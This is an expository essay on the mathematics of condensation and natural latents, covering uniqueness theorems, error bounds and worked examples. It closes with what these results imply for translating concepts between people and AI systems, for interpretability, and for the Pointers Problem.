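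This gives the two conditions of Eisenstat's Theorem 5.10, as Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, restate it. A condensation is perfect if and only if

- each latent is a function of every single observable in its scope, and
- the latents satisfy a Bayes net in which the parents of each latent are the latents with strictly wider scopes.

These conditions resemble redundancy and mediation. For two observables, a perfect condensation exists exactly when an exact natural latent does. Two flips of a coin from the bag therefore have no perfect condensation. If Λ({1, 2}) is the kind of coin, the score gap is 0.469 bits for one flip and 0.258 bits for both. If Λ({1, 2}) is a constant, the gap is zero for one flip but 0.320 bits for both.

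With three observables, condensation covers more cases than natural latents do. For the three coin tosses, let Λ({1, 2}) be b, Λ({2, 3}) be c and Λ({1, 3}) be a, with every other latent constant. Describing one observable takes 2 bits, and describing two or three takes 3 bits. These figures equal the entropies, so the condensation is perfect even though no natural latent exists.

Some distributions have no good condensation. Demski attributes this to negative interaction information, which arises when observables share little information in pairs but depend on each other as a group. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let X₃ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Any two of the three are independent, so a latent that can be read from each of two bits separately must be constant. If we store the three bits separately, a query about all three takes 3 bits, though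 their joint entropy is only 2. We could instead store X₁ under {1, 3} and X₂ under {2, 3}, but then a query about X₃ alone would take 2 bits, though its entropy is only 1.

### What two perfect condensations share

Suppose Alice and Bob both have perfect condensations of the same observables, with the same joint distribution. Let Λᴬ(↑S) be all of Alice's latents whose scopes contain S, including the latent with scope S, and let Λᴮ(↑S) be the same collection for Bob. Eisenstat's Theorem 5.15 guarantees that Λᴬ(↑S) and Λᴮ(↑S) determine each other for every S. It doesn't guarantee this for Alice's and Bob's individual latents of the same scope.

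The three words show why the theorem needs the wider latents. Alice stores the topic and, for word 1, a bit for whether it is the first or second word on the topic's list. Bob stores the topic and the whole word. Both condensations are perfect, but Alice's bit alone can't distinguish "cat" from "hammer", while the bit and the topic together determine the word.

The proof applies Theorem 1 (a mediator determines a redund) several times. Suppose the scope S is {1, 2, 3}. Each of the three observables determines Λᴬ(↑S), because Alice's condensation is perfect. Bob's latents whose scopes include X₁ determine X₁, so they also determine Λᴬ(↑S). The same is true of his latents whose scopes include X₂. By the Bayes net condition, these two collections are independent given the latents they share, whose scopes include both X₁ and X₂, so by Theorem 1 the shared latents determine Λᴬ(↑S). Repeating the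 step with X₃ shows that Λᴮ(↑S), Bob's latents whose scopes include all three observables, determines Λᴬ(↑S).

### When the scores are not perfect

The same argument gives an error bound. Let Y be any of Alice's latents, or several taken together. Choose groups of observables G₁, …, Gₘ, which may overlap, and keep only those of Bob's latents whose scopes overlap every group. Applying the approximate version of Theorem 1 at each step gives

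H(Y | the latents Bob keeps) ≤ H(Y|G₁) + … + H(Y|Gₘ) + (m − 1)μ

Here μ is Bob's Markov error, the most dependence that can remain between two collections of his latents once the latents they share are known. A collection that contains a latent must also contain all the latents above it. As in the bounds for natural latents, we can calculate each term from one agent's model, so the inequality holds however the two models are related.

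If each group is a single observable from S, Bob keeps exactly Λᴮ(↑S). Suppose both agents' score gaps are at most ε. The reply to Eisenstat proves that Alice's reconstruction errors and Bob's Markov error are then also at most ε. Bob's latents therefore leave at most (2n − 1)ε bits of uncertainty about Λᴬ(↑S), where n is the number of observables in S. For two observables the bound is 3ε, the same as for natural latents. For a hundred observables and a gap of 0.01 bits, the bound is 1.99 bits, which may be too weak to be useful.

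Larger groups give a smaller error but let Bob keep more latents. If we divide the hundred observables into two groups of fifty, the bound falls to 0.03 bits, but Bob keeps every latent whose scope overlaps both halves.

The choice of groups also helps when Alice and Bob file the same information under different sets of words. Suppose Alice files the topic under all three words and Bob files it under words 2 and 3. None of Bob's latents with all three words in scope reveals the topic, so Λᴮ(↑{1, 2, 3}) leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about hers. If the groups are word 2 and word 3, the latents selected from Bob include the topic and no uncertainty is left. The bound as written still allows 1 bit, because μ is a worst case over all of Bob's latents, and his separate copy of word 1 shares the topic with the latent filed under words 2 and 3. The proof requires only the dependence between the two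 collections it compares. That dependence is zero here, so using it in place of μ makes the bound zero too.

Eisenstat's objectivity theorem, Theorem 6.8, uses this kind of freedom. According to Gillen and Chiang, we would usually choose a set of latents slightly larger than Λᴮ(↑S), to capture information that has leaked into neighbouring concepts. The theorem then bounds the remaining uncertainty using conditional mutual information terms that measure how badly the Bayes net structure fails. (*Elementary Condensation* gives different numbers, 4.15 for the exact theorem and 5.8 for the approximate one.)

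### Clusters within groups

Gillen and Chiang illustrate the theory with 36 random points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. The centres of the clusters in one group are fairly close together. All the clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals.

We could model the data by generating each point from the ones before it. This gives a perfect score for the first ten points, or any other run of points from the start, but describing the last point alone requires all the earlier points. A neural network that generates all the points from a single list of random numbers has a good score only for all 36 points together.

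A third model has one latent for the shape, one for each group's centre, one for each cluster's centre and one for the remaining noise in each point. It has 43 latents in total, while there are about 69 billion possible scopes. Its score is close to the minimum for most sets of points.

The remaining gap depends on how precisely the chosen points determine the relevant latents. A single point gives a fairly good estimate of its cluster's centre but very little information about the cluster's shape. Good condensations are therefore possible mainly when a few observations are enough to estimate each shared latent, as with natural latents.

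### From condensations to natural latents and back

Gillen and Chiang prove that a condensation contains many natural latents in the weaker sense. If the score gaps are at most ε, then for any set of observables, the latents whose scopes contain at least two of them together form a mediator over the set, with error at most ε. This collection is also weakly redundant to within ε, because each latent still has one of the chosen observables in its scope after any one is removed, and the score gap for the remaining observables bounds the uncertainty about the whole collection.

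Strong redundancy also requires the latents whose scopes contain all the chosen observables to nearly determine any latents that only some of those observables share. If this holds, the latents common to all the chosen observables form an approximate natural latent in the usual sense.

Two points from the same cluster meet this condition because they share the cluster's centre, the group's centre and the shape. If we add a point from the other cluster in the group, that point doesn't reveal the cluster centre the first two share. The shared latents are then only weakly redundant, even if each point gives an excellent estimate of its own cluster's centre.

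The converse is simpler. A natural latent Λ can serve as the latent with the widest scope, with each Λ({i}) a copy of Xᵢ and the other latents constant. For any query, the score gap is the dependence that Λ doesn't explain plus the uncertainty about Λ that remains given the chosen observables. The gap is at most 2ε if Λ's mediation and redundancy errors are each at most ε.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have an exact natural latent and make it the widest latent of a condensation. No latent is above it, so Theorem 5.15 implies that Alice's and Bob's natural latents determine each other. Wentworth and Lorell's isomorphism corollary is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

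Their one-way result assumes less about Bob's latent, which only has to be a mediator. The error bound above covers this case, because it depends only on how well the observables reveal Alice's latents and how well Bob's latents explain dependence. Theorem 5.15 doesn't, because it requires both condensations to be perfect. If Bob's widest latent is a mediator Λ and his narrow ones are copies of the observables, applying the bound to two groups of one observable each gives Theorem 1.

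### Almost perfect condensation

Requiring a good score for every query is demanding. Suppose the observables are 100 flips of one coin from the bag. Any ten flips leave only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the kind of coin. But if the kind of coin is the widest latent, describing a single flip takes 1.469 bits, while the flip's entropy is 1 bit.

*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) proposes a different condition, almost perfect condensation, that allows for cases like this. It limits the number of nonconstant latents, requires a small Markov error, and requires that any set containing more than k of the observables in a latent's scope nearly determine that latent. The coin satisfies this with k = 9.

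The reply to Eisenstat proves that low score gaps imply the reconstruction and Markov error conditions, but not the limit on the number of latents. The converse needs a stronger reconstruction condition, because the original one allows large gaps for small queries, as with the single flip.

Eisenstat outlines how to use these conditions in the objectivity theorem. To remove one of Bob's latents from the translation, we choose the group of all observables outside its scope. Removing the latent adds little error if that group contains more than k of the observables in the scope of Alice's latent. We can therefore remove every latent of Bob's whose scope omits more than k of those observables. Each remaining latent's scope contains nearly all of the scope of Alice's latent, and together the remaining latents nearly determine Alice's latent.

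Matching latents one to one requires them to be well separated, so that their scopes can't be mistaken for each other. This means that for any two scopes, at least one must contain more than k observables that the other lacks. There is an exception for latents that serve only one observable. If Alice's and Bob's latents are all well separated, Eisenstat expects a one-to-one matching in which matched latents nearly determine each other. If only Bob's are well separated, Alice's latents should fall into groups, each matching one of his. If neither agent's latents are well separated, a small set of latents in one model should still determine each latent in the other.

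Eisenstat writes that theorems like these can be proved, but he neither states them precisely nor proves them in the post. They are less well established than Theorem 6.8, which his 2025 paper proves.

His example uses dice with independent biases. Suppose ten dice come from a bag with a few distinct kinds. Someone rolls every pair 20 times and records only the sums. This gives 900 observations, and each die contributes to 180 of them. Any two dice share 20 observations, so each die's scope contains 160 that the other's lacks. The biases are well separated for any k below 160, and that many sums can be enough to identify the kind of die.

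The bound also doesn't become very large in this example. Bob has 910 latents, one for each of the 900 observations and each of the ten biases, and removing the 909 unwanted ones individually would be wasteful. They can instead be removed using nine groups of observations, one for each die other than the one whose bias Alice wants. Each group contains the observations that don't involve its die, and it removes that die's bias and the latents for all the sums the die contributed to. Together, the nine groups leave only the bias Alice wants.

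### The random walk

The number of observations may not indicate how much they reveal. In Eisenstat's example, a latent describes the approximate shape of a region in a picture, and each observable is the colour of one point. A hundred points close together reveal less about the shape than a hundred spread across the region. He therefore suggests replacing "more than k observables" with a relation that suits the data, such as having an observation near every part of the region. Ideally, the data would determine the relation, but he has no general rule for choosing it.

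Another difficulty arises when one feature is only slightly larger than another. In a picture, a tree has a wider scope than one of its branches. To separate the two latents, the tree's scope must contain more than k points outside the branch. If the branch is large, someone may also need to see it to infer the shape of the whole tree. The same k controls both requirements, so they can conflict when the tree and the branch are similar in size.

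A random walk is a simple test case without clear separation. The walk starts from a known position, and each step moves it up or down by one with equal probability. The observables are its positions at successive times. We can build a condensation by cutting the whole period in two at some time and using the position at that time as the widest latent, then cutting each part again until every interval contains a single time.

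The walk's future is independent of its past given its present position, so the Markov error is zero wherever the cuts are. Two agents who choose different cuts will therefore both have exact Bayes nets, but their latents won't match one to one.

For example, suppose Alice first cuts a walk of 1,000 steps at step 500, and Bob first cuts it at step 510. Alice's latent, the position at step 500, has about 5.5 bits of entropy. Given Bob's latent, about 2.7 bits of uncertainty about hers remain. If he also has a cut at step 490 further down his tree, the uncertainty falls to about 2.2 bits. With cuts at steps 498 and 502, it falls to just under 1 bit. Alice's single latent corresponds to a few of Bob's, from several levels of his tree.

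Eisenstat describes this as a few-to-one relation, in which a small number of variables in one tree determine each variable in the other. He expects the objectivity theorem to give such a result but presents this as an open problem, and he asks whether the result could be improved. He also asks whether the analysis extends to the Ising model, a model of magnetism that has similar patterns at every scale near its critical temperature. Physicists describe the model with coarse-grained variables, and a suitable theorem could show how two choices of those variables are related.

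### Condensation with short programs

Demski's notebooks also suggest a version of condensation without probabilities. The observables and latents are strings, and the score is the total length of the strings fetched. As with natural latents, such a version would apply to particular data instead of a distribution.

*A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a difficulty with short observations. Suppose the data are 1,000 random bits, of which 70% are ones, and each bit is a separate observable. A good compression takes about 881 bits, plus a few to record the percentage. The natural condensation would have one string for the percentage and one for each bit. But a string that distinguishes a one from a zero takes at least 1 bit, so the strings for the 1,000 bits total at least 1,000 bits, and knowing the percentage saves nothing.

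The condensation could leave out the percentage, but that would discard the shared concept. It could instead compress the bits in groups, but then a query about one bit would have to fetch its whole group. Eisenstat may have a solution in which the widest latent generates a probability distribution over the other latents. The score would use that distribution to count fractions of a bit. The post describes his approach as possibly unfinished and unpublished.

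### Trained networks and identifiability

Condensation describes what makes a set of latents good but gives no algorithm for finding one. Kirchner computed scores for features taken from small language models, choosing each feature's scope based on which word positions it correlated with. On artificial data with seven known concepts, a sparse autoencoder (a method that looks for features of which only a few are active at once) achieved 86% of the improvement the true concepts would give. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, did better on a task where the shared concept was a choice among 50 words. These results suggest that the score can distinguish between methods, but Kirchner didn't test whether two sets of features with good scores agree. He proposes training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing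 their features.

Machine-learning researchers also prove uniqueness results, under the name of identifiability. They usually assume that the data come from a particular family of models with true hidden variables, and ask whether the observed distribution determines those variables up to some harmless change, such as relabeling. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) proves that if hidden concepts generate both a text and its next word, and the data are sufficiently diverse, then a language model's internal representation of the text is approximately a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. In *Concept Modulation Models*, Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe most existing identifiability guarantees as specific to one kind of model, and propose a common framework based on how the data vary across observed attributes. Natural latents and condensation place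 conditions on how each agent's latents relate to observables that both agents predict in the same way, and don't require a shared family of models or a true set of hidden variables.

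## What do the theorems imply about concepts passing between minds?

Wentworth and Lorell end their September 2025 paper by applying the theorems to three questions: when agents with different concepts can translate between them, when scientific concepts survive a change of theory, and why different minds might come to use the same concepts. The theorems answer the first two if certain premises hold. The paper answers the third only with what "we should intuitively expect".

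### Translation between agents

Theorem 2 answers the first question, and it applies equally to two people from different cultures and to a person and an AI. If both agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and their latents fully explain how those parts are related, either agent can guarantee a translation by using a natural latent. The theorem proves that a function from one agent's latents to the other's exists, but it doesn't provide the function.

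*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes how someone could use this to study Bob's neural network. In the earlier example of the biased die, X₁ is the first 100 numbers and X₂ is the next 100. A researcher looks through the network's activations and checks how they relate to the two sets of numbers:

- If some activations mediate between the two sets, they must encode the bias, and possibly other things too.
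- If either set alone is enough to estimate some activations, the bias must determine them. They might encode only how often the die lands on 1 or 2.
- If the same activations pass both checks, they are equivalent to the bias.

The checks aren't specific to dice, so the researcher can run them without knowing what to look for. But for a roughly fair die, 100 rolls leave the chance of each face uncertain by about four percentage points, so the equivalence holds only for a coarse version of the bias.

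The post contrasts this with reducing a network to a simpler circuit that does the same thing, which doesn't show what the parts of the circuit represent. To learn that, researchers have to match latents in the network to latents in people's minds. The post considers this the harder and more valuable part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The theorems offer a way to confirm a match, but researchers still have to find activations that pass the checks.

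### Concepts that outlive a theory

The second application replaces Alice and Bob with an old scientific theory and its successor. If the old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and the new theory has latents that explain all the interactions between those parts, then any natural latent over them carries into the new theory. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their work is likely to survive into future paradigms.

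For example, let the observables be the motions of Earth and Mars. In Newton's theory, the size and period of either orbit reveal the Sun's mass. The two orbits are nearly independent given that mass, because the planets barely affect each other. The Sun's mass, rounded to a sensible precision, is therefore an approximate natural latent. General relativity also has to explain why the orbits are related, so its latents should determine the Sun's mass. They do, and in that theory the same number describes how strongly the Sun curves spacetime.

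Physicists abandoned Newton's idea that masses pull on each other at a distance, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that they would have kept it. The theorem is about a variable's value and how that value relates to the observables, so two theories can match on both and still include completely different accounts of what the variable is.

The theorems' premises are hard to meet because a new theory usually corrects some of the old one's predictions, and the error bounds don't cover even a small disagreement about the observables. General relativity and Newton's theory disagree slightly about orbits, so the paper's example of a change of theory doesn't strictly meet the premises.

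One way to avoid this is to apply Theorem 1 entirely within the new theory. General relativity also predicts that the two orbits give almost the same value for the Sun's mass. The mass is therefore an approximate redund in the new theory, and any latent that explains the connection between the orbits nearly determines it, even if the two theories disagree about everything else. Scientists today could check which of their concepts they can measure in several independent ways, but they would have to guess whether a future theory will still expect those measurements to agree.

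Wentworth and Lorell also ask in their introduction how a psychologist could justify a factor model, but they don't return to the question in their conclusion. The theorems imply a demanding condition, that each half of a set of mental tests should be enough to determine the factor. If the two half-scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, they share about 1.2 bits of information. By the earlier bound for Gaussian variables, any factor that fully explains the correlation has a redundancy error of at least 0.46 bits for one of the halves, so another psychologist could explain the same scores with a noticeably different factor.

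### Why minds might converge

The paper gives two reasons to expect different systems to converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel will tend to represent it. It is also the largest redund, so a system whose reasoning must still work when any single input fails will tend to track it.

The example with two people picking numbers from {1, 2} or {3, 4} shows when the channel argument works. Suppose one part of a system sees X₁ and sends a message to a second part, which predicts X₂. One bit is enough for the best possible prediction, and if the channel carries only one bit, that bit has to be the block label, "low" or "high". With two bits, the first part could send the exact number, and the system might never represent the block separately. If the second part only has to predict whether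 X₂ is odd or even, X₁ doesn't help, so no message is needed.

The argument from unreliable inputs has a similar weakness. A fire alarm with two sensors may only need to detect whether the temperature is above 50°C. That fact is a redund, but the alarm doesn't need to track the other information the sensors share.

Whether a learner represents a natural latent depends on its task and its limits. The theorems assume nothing about either and start with two agents who already have latents. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's earlier work, separates the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the hypothesis that particular mathematics describes those abstractions. A proof about the mathematics doesn't establish what systems learn.

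Researchers have found similarities between neural networks, which is evidence that different systems learn similar abstractions. But these networks mostly learn from text and photographs that people made, so shared training data could explain much of the similarity. A reviewer of the December 2023 post described the sort of theorem that would help. It would prove, for some design of agent with limited resources, that the agent's model of a well-understood environment will contain parts that match the environment, and that some of these parts will stay the same as the agent learns more.

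### A translation that nobody can carry out

Even when a translation exists, it may be impossible to compute in practice. The following example is only an illustration. Let u be a random string of 256 bits, and let g be a one-way permutation, a rule that rearranges the set of 256-bit strings and is easy to apply but infeasible to reverse. (Cryptographers have plausible candidates for such rules, but nobody has proved that any exist.) The observables are

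X₁ = g(u), X₂ = g(g(u))

Alice's latent is u. Each observable determines u, because a permutation sends different strings to different results. Given u, both observables are fixed, so they are independent. Therefore u is an exact natural latent, with 256 bits of entropy.

Bob's latent is g(u). In his model, X₁ is a random string and X₂ is g(X₁). This model makes exactly the same predictions as Alice's. His latent is also an exact natural latent, so each latent determines the other with no error.

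Alice can translate her latent into Bob's by applying g once. Bob has to reverse g to translate his latent into hers, and trying every string could take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. Seeing both observables doesn't help, because he can already compute X₂ from X₁. Examples of correct translations don't help either, because he can make his own by choosing strings and applying g.

Redundancy has the same limitation, because X₁ reveals u only to someone who can reverse g. In public-key cryptography, only the owner of a secret key can reverse a given rule. If Alice has the key for g, Bob can send her g(u) and she can complete the translation.

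The proof of Theorem 1 suggests a general method for translating Bob's latent into Alice's. Bob uses his model to simulate a value of X₁ that fits the value of his latent. Alice then works out her latent from the simulated value, as she would from a real one. In the exact case, this always gives the right answer. If X₁ determines Alice's latent exactly but Bob's latent determines Alice's only approximately, the chance of a wrong answer is at most H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ), measured in bits.

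Bob must be able to simulate the observable, and Alice must be able to interpret it. Both could be easy for a bicycle's colour, but the simulation would be hopeless for a chunk of gas described molecule by molecule, unless there were some shortcut. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 post asked whether they had tried to implement an algorithm based on the proof, which might one day help with "mapping an alien Bayesian network to a human one". The replies addressed only the reader's other questions.

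A translation can also be too long to write down. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, from June 2024, Wentworth considers what would follow if AI systems thought in concepts alien to people, as the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects. In an extreme case, a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's internal language would be too long to fit in the system. In the string example, by contrast, the translation is short (try every string until g gives the right result) but takes too long to run. The version of the theory based on short programs doesn't solve this problem, because it limits a program's length but not its running time.

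### Information without a concept

Theorem 2 guarantees that Bob's latents determine Alice's concept, but Bob may not have that concept himself. The reviewer of the December 2023 post gave the example of a mind with a lot of computing power, which might drop the concept of a tree in favour of a complete list of kinds of tree. Anyone who knows exactly what kind of plant something is can work out whether it's a tree, so the theorems still hold. The reviewer thought this was fine for communication but less so for interpretability or for joining two models by hand.

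Suppose Bob's model distinguishes 1,000 kinds of plant. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort these into two groups, and one of them separates trees from everything else. Bob's latent determines all of these groupings, including many that no one would ever use, but nothing in his model has to mark out the one that Alice calls "tree".

The information may also be spread across Bob's variables so that no single one reveals it. In the example with the two number-pickers, suppose Bob's latent consists of two bits. The first is an unrelated coin toss. The second is 1 if the toss is heads and the block is "low", or if the toss is tails and the block is "high", and 0 otherwise. Together the bits determine the block, so the pair is an exact mediator, but neither bit alone gives any information about the block. A researcher who checked Bob's variables one at a time would conclude that he had nothing like Alice's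 concept.

This matters to anyone who wants to give an AI a goal. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* discusses the Pointers Problem, which is that people care about things like friends and cool-looking trees, which are latent variables in their own models of the world. People cared about these things long before anyone knew about the quantum fields they consist of. An AI that is supposed to pursue human values therefore has to connect its goals to its own version of these variables, not just keep track of what people mean by their words. If "tree" exists in its model only as one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible groupings, someone still has to find the right one.

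"Tree" may not be a single natural latent. In the post, Wentworth and Lorell say that everyday concepts, such as cars, rolling and orange-ness, probably involve several latents that meet different conditions. At the time, they were working on a simple model of clustering with two sets of latents, each natural over different variables once the other is known. They regard natural latents as a basic tool for building such structures, but would need further theorems to show that the structures match between agents.

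### Which latent does a word name?

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those latents. They acknowledge that it would still be difficult to match each word to its latent and to the parts of the world the latent concerns.

The two diaries from earlier show how natural latents could make this easier. Each day is rainy or dry, and either candidate A or candidate B wins the election, so there are four kinds of day. Bob hears Alice use an unfamiliar word for some days and not others. The word could describe any of 16 combinations of these kinds. If she uses it for a rainy day when A wins and for a rainy day when B wins, four possibilities remain, because Bob doesn't know whether it also covers either kind of dry day.

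Now suppose Bob assumes that the word describes a value of one of the two natural latents that each concern a single fact. Then it must mean "rainy", "dry", "A won" or "B won". After the first use, only "rainy" and "A won" remain possible, and after the second, only "rainy" does. This could help explain how children learn words from so few examples, but only if Alice's words name natural latents and Bob considers the same ones, and the theorems don't establish either condition.

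A word can also refer to a latent whose value nobody knows. For example, a tree species' typical genome is roughly a natural latent over groups of its trees, since each large group reveals it and it explains much of what the groups have in common. Long before anyone could read a genome, people could infer that trees of one species shared some hereditary information, and they could talk about it and learn more about it without being able to state it.

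### Concepts about the mind itself

Some facts that people care about, like the diarist's vote, leave no trace in the shared observables. Other concepts may be hard to translate because they depend on the workings of the mind that uses them.

A reply to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* argues that an AI's concepts will probably resemble ours where they serve only to predict the natural world. It wouldn't be surprising, for instance, if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. The reply predicts less overlap for concepts about possible actions, and much less for "reflective" concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. An AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because ease isn't a feature of the environment and the AI has nothing like effort. The reply describes human values as heavily reflective too.

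Another commenter replied that an AI that predicts people well would need to model whatever drives their behaviour, so it would probably represent human values fairly explicitly, even if it didn't share them. The commenter compared this to predicting students' mistakes on a maths problem, which is easier if you know the right answer.

The theorems give this answer some support. Suppose X₁ records how long one large group of readers spends on a text, and X₂ records how many mistakes another group makes when summarizing it. If either record alone reveals how easy people find the text, that ease is a redund. Any latent that explains the connection between the two records must then determine that ease, whether or not the AI finds anything easy itself. The AI would therefore have a concept of what is easy for people, which is enough for translation. But as the commenter also noted, there is little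 reason to expect the AI's own values to relate to its representation of ours in a way we would like.

Wentworth thinks there is about a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that AI concepts will be alien in the places that matter. The theorems don't settle this disagreement, because both could accept every proof and still differ about how many human concepts meet the theorems' conditions and how long the translations would be.

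### Minds that predict better than people

In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 post, a reader drew a hopeful conclusion about superintelligence. If the theorems still held when agents only nearly agreed about the observables, Alice's and Bob's concepts would have to match wherever his predictions weren't much worse than hers, even if she were much smarter and could extract more information from the same data. A superintelligence would then have latents that map onto humanity's for any part of reality that it didn't model much better than people do.

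Wentworth confirmed the reasoning, but repeated that the theorems aren't always robust to small disagreements about the observables. A small advantage in prediction can also add up over many observations. Suppose the AI's probabilities are correct and people's log loss averages 0.001 bits more per observation. Over 100 observations the divergence is 0.1 bits, so their probabilities for any event differ by at most about 0.19. Over a million observations the divergence is 1,000 bits, far more than the 50 bits that separated the two agents in the channel example.

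The argument about the Sun's mass offers a better reason for hope, because it doesn't require the AI and people to have nearly the same distribution. An AI will presumably expect two good thermometers in a well-mixed room to agree, however well it predicts. Temperature is then a redund in the AI's own model, and any latents that explain the connection between the readings must determine the temperature.

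This remains true even if the AI notices patterns that people miss. Suppose a container of gas was once colder at one end. In principle, the deterministic motion of the molecules preserves subtle correlations between distant chunks, and an AI with enough computing power could use them. For that AI, temperature would no longer explain all the dependence between the chunks, so it wouldn't be a natural latent. But either chunk would still reveal the temperature, so the AI's fuller explanation would have to include it.

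The argument fails for concepts that depend on a mistake. Suppose doctors treat two symptoms as signs of one disease, but the AI knows that the symptoms have separate causes and usually occur apart. The disease isn't a redund in the AI's model, so nothing guarantees that the AI's latents determine it.

### Language models

In the same discussion, Wentworth wrote that anyone trying to apply this work directly to large language models is "probably very deeply confused" about natural abstractions, language and intelligence. He didn't give detailed reasons. He plans to work out the core of a theory of agency first, then find a way to put it into practice.

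The theorems suggest one reason for caution. Text is the only observable that a language model trained only on text shares with people. You can tell from either half of a long article what language it's in and roughly what it's about, so any latent in the model that fully explains the connection between the halves must determine those things. But a person's concept of a dog also explains sights, sounds and smells, which the model has no distribution over. Agreement about text guarantees a translation only for the parts of the concept that can be determined from the text.
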